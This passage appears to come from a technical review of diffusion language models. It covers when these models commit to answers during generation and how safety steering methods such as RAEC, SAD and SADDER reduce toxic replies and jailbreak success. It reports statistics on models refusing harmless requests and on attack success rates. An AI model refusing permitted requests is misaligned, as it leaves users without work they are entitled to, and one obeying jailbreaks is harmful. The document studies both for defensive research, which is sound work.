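RAEC is based on the assumption that settling a refusal early is good, but settling a mathematical answer early often does harm. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tracked when diffusion language models fixed their final answers to competition problems. In LLaDA, with room for 512 tokens, the typical answer was fixed 23% of the way through the run, while the typical word of the reasoning that precedes it in the text was fixed at 50%. In 74% of replies, the answer was fixed before most of its reasoning.

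Restricting the sampler to positions within 16 of the first gap raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The benefit almost disappeared when the model had room for 1,024 tokens, because it then finished most of the reasoning first. Dream usually wrote its reasoning first at every length.

*HiLo-RD* (2026) reports a similar effect of limited space, based on 155 problems that a model got wrong with 512 positions but right with 1,024. With 512 positions, the model committed to part of an answer near the end of the sequence before completing the reasoning, and delaying that commitment helped it recover.

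Hard problems could cause both early answers and mistakes, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with one position reserved for the answer, and prevented the models from filling that position until about halfway through the run. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning word that the model would otherwise have written at about the same time as the answer. Accuracy was higher when they delayed the answer than when they delayed the reasoning word, at 90.0% versus 87.5% for LLaDA and 69.7% versus 55.8% for Dream.

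When RAEC writes a refusal at the third step, it likewise decides before the model has written much else. If judgements about harm also improve with more text, RAEC may refuse some requests that the model would later have identified as harmless. The choice of which predictions to make permanent affects the result even with the same network. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) treats this choice as a separate steering method, and varies it while keeping the network and any other steering fixed.

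### How long guidance is needed

A reply can also be committed to a general property before its words exist. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured this by switching off classifier-free guidance partway through a run. They asked LLaDA for text that met a requirement, such as including certain words, keeping to a length or expressing a particular sentiment. After the switch the model still had the prompt, but the sampler no longer amplified its effect. They define the commitment horizon as the earliest step t for which

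S(s) ≥ S(T) − ε for every s ≥ t

S(s) is the success rate when guidance stops at step s, S(T) is the success rate with guidance throughout, and ε is the acceptable loss.

The median horizon came 16% to 42% of the way through the run in 12 of the 13 tasks. At the median horizon for keywords, length and sentiment, 55% to 78% of the positions were still masked. These medians exclude prompts for which the researchers found no safe stopping point in the first 60% of the run. Such prompts made up 4% to 49% of the prompts in those 12 tasks and all of the prompts in the thirteenth, where the model rarely succeeded.

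Zhou and colleagues also derive how much a single guided step can help. For weak guidance, the gain in the chance of success is approximately

w · Cov(δ, q)

Here w is the strength of guidance, δ is how much guidance favours each possible next state, and q is that state's chance of success without further guidance. The covariance is large when guidance favours the states that are more likely to succeed. Suppose two next states are equally likely, with chances of success of 90% and 30%. With w = 0.2 and δ equal to 0.5 for the better state and −0.5 for the other, one step raises the overall chance from 60% to about 63%. If the chances are 85% and 84%, the same step adds only about 0.05 percentage points. Guidance stops mattering once all the likely continuations have similar chances of success. The early horizons are an experimental finding, because the formula doesn't determine when this happens.

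None of the tasks concerned safety. A reply meets a keyword requirement as soon as it contains the keyword, but it has to stay safe to its last sentence. The closest task was writing without commas, where a single comma anywhere counts as failure. Its median horizon was also early, at 24% of the run, but avoiding commas is much simpler than avoiding harm.

### Steering away from unsafe texts

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapted the image method Safe Denoiser to text. Their version, SAD, stores 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts and steers the model's predictions away from the ones that best fit the unfinished reply. In the exact formula, the weight of a stored text is

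α_t^(number of matching tokens) · (1 − α_t)^(number of masked positions)

where α_t is the share of tokens that would be visible at that noise level. The weight is zero if even one written token differs from the stored text. A reply that the model is composing soon differs from every stored text, so SAD uses a relaxed version that tolerates mismatches. It then gives each word a new probability proportional to

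p · (p/u)^b

where p is the model's own probability for the word, u is its share in the weighted unsafe texts at that position, and b is the strength of the push. Suppose two words are equally likely under the model, but one has a share of 60% in the unsafe texts and the other 1%. With b = 0.5, the first becomes about 7.7 times less likely than the second.

This comparison is crude at the start. Before the sampler has written anything, all the stored texts fit equally well, so u only reflects how often each word occurs at that position in the collection. The method also compares texts position by position, so it may miss a harmful sentence shifted by one word.

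Yusuf and colleagues state that the practical version of SAD is "not a safety certificate", although the abstract describes steering towards "provably safe regions". On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, SAD reduced the share of unsafe replies from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA's base version, and from 38.4% to 32.6% for an earlier model. It worked best when applied during roughly the first quarter of the run. Guiding for longer made the text less fluent without making it safer, and guidance that began later had little effect. Safety-Guided Flow shows the same pattern in images.

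By contrast, guidance reduced copying of training text more when it continued for three-quarters of the run than when it stopped halfway. Copying depends on exact wording, and a masked model leaves much of that wording open until late in the run.

The results against attacks are mixed. For instruction-tuned LLaDA, SAD lowered one attack's success rate from 45.6% to 29.6%, but another's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the setting with the lowest attack success rate for each defence.

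On harmful prompts without a special attack, SAD barely changed the ASR, from 4.6% to 4.2%, but the share of replies that the researchers' detector counted as refusals fell from 87% to 7%. SAD had replaced most refusals with replies that the judge did not consider harmful. Some of these may have been useful, and others may have been vague or incoherent. The stored texts that SAD steered away from were another model's replies to harmful requests, so if some of them contained refusal phrases, SAD would have steered away from refusing too.

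### Changing tokens that are already written

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SADDER, the successor to SAD. SADDER applies SAD only at positions where the network's activations are closer to the average for harmful replies than to the average for safe ones.

In masked models, the main version of SADDER changes only the predictions for positions that are still masked, although the R in its name stands for "revision". An optional addition can reopen written positions, but the main results do not use it. Uniform-state models, a newer type that includes DiffusionGemma, start from random tokens instead of masks and can replace any token at any step, so there SADDER can change written tokens directly.

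On one set of toxic prompts, LLaDA's base version gave unsafe replies 38.6% of the time without a safeguard, 32.4% with SAD and 29.4% with SADDER. SADDER also did less damage to harmless text than SAD. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, was 17.5 without a safeguard, 30.0 with SAD and 18.4 with SADDER. On a second set of prompts, SAD was slightly safer than SADDER, but its text was again less fluent.

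The ability to revise gave SADDER no consistent advantage. In one uniform-state model, SADDER reduced unsafe replies from 68.5% to 45.9%, slightly better than SAD's best result of 47.4%. In the other, SAD was safer at every strength tested. SADDER also did not solve the problem of refusals. A version that first applied SAD at every position and then only at selected ones lowered Dream's refusals of harmless requests from 55.5% to 17.9%, but it raised harmful replies to similar-sounding requests that were dangerous from 0% to 6.9%.

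Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that revision helps. They took runs that were heading for failure, reopened a few written positions and let guided generation continue. When they did this early enough, the success rate rose from 23% to between 37% and 41%. How they chose the positions made little difference, so the benefit seems to come mainly from being able to change something. An early mistake in a masked model can therefore sometimes be corrected, if the sampler allows changes.

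Other designs restrict the order in which tokens are written. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) describes a decoder that completes one block of text at a time from left to right, and can revise written tokens only within the current block. The order of writing can therefore differ from the order of the text within a block, but not between blocks. Wang and colleagues tested simpler models and caution that their findings may not apply to more complex designs.

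### How narrow a critical window can be

The theory of critical windows also gives different results for these types of model. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, studied a random collection of e^(κd) binary sequences, where d is the length of each sequence and κ sets the size of the collection. During generation there is a window in which the sample becomes tied to one particular sequence. In a masked model, this window takes up a share of the noise levels on the order of

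log(d) / d

In uniform-state models and models that add continuous noise to text, the window's share is on the order of the square root of its share in masked models. If sequences become four times as long, the share shrinks to roughly a quarter of its previous value in masked models and half in the others, ignoring the logarithm.

The masked window is so narrow because each revealed position rules out about half of the remaining wrong sequences. With d = 128 and κ = 0.2, the collection contains about 130 billion sequences. After 32 positions, about 30 wrong sequences still fit, and after 42 the chance that any fits is about 3%, so the choice goes from open to nearly certain within about ten positions. In the other types of model, every position gives partial and noisy evidence, which makes the transition more gradual.

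Chen and Wang use this result to compare how quickly the models can generate text. For these collections, a sampler needs on the order of √d network evaluations in the other two types of model and on the order of d in masked models, up to logarithmic factors. The difference arises because the masked window is harder to find, not because masked models can't revise their tokens, as is usually claimed.

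If a choice between a harmful and a harmless reply behaved this way, a safeguard that acted at only one moment would need more precise timing in a masked model. But random sequences have no grammar, topic or stock phrases, so they are a poor guide to when such a choice occurs in real text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the horizon varied widely between prompts, and the type of requirement explained only about 10% of the variation. A safeguard for masked models is therefore more likely to cover the right moment if it acts over a range of early steps, as RAEC and SAD do, than if it acts at one fixed step for every prompt.
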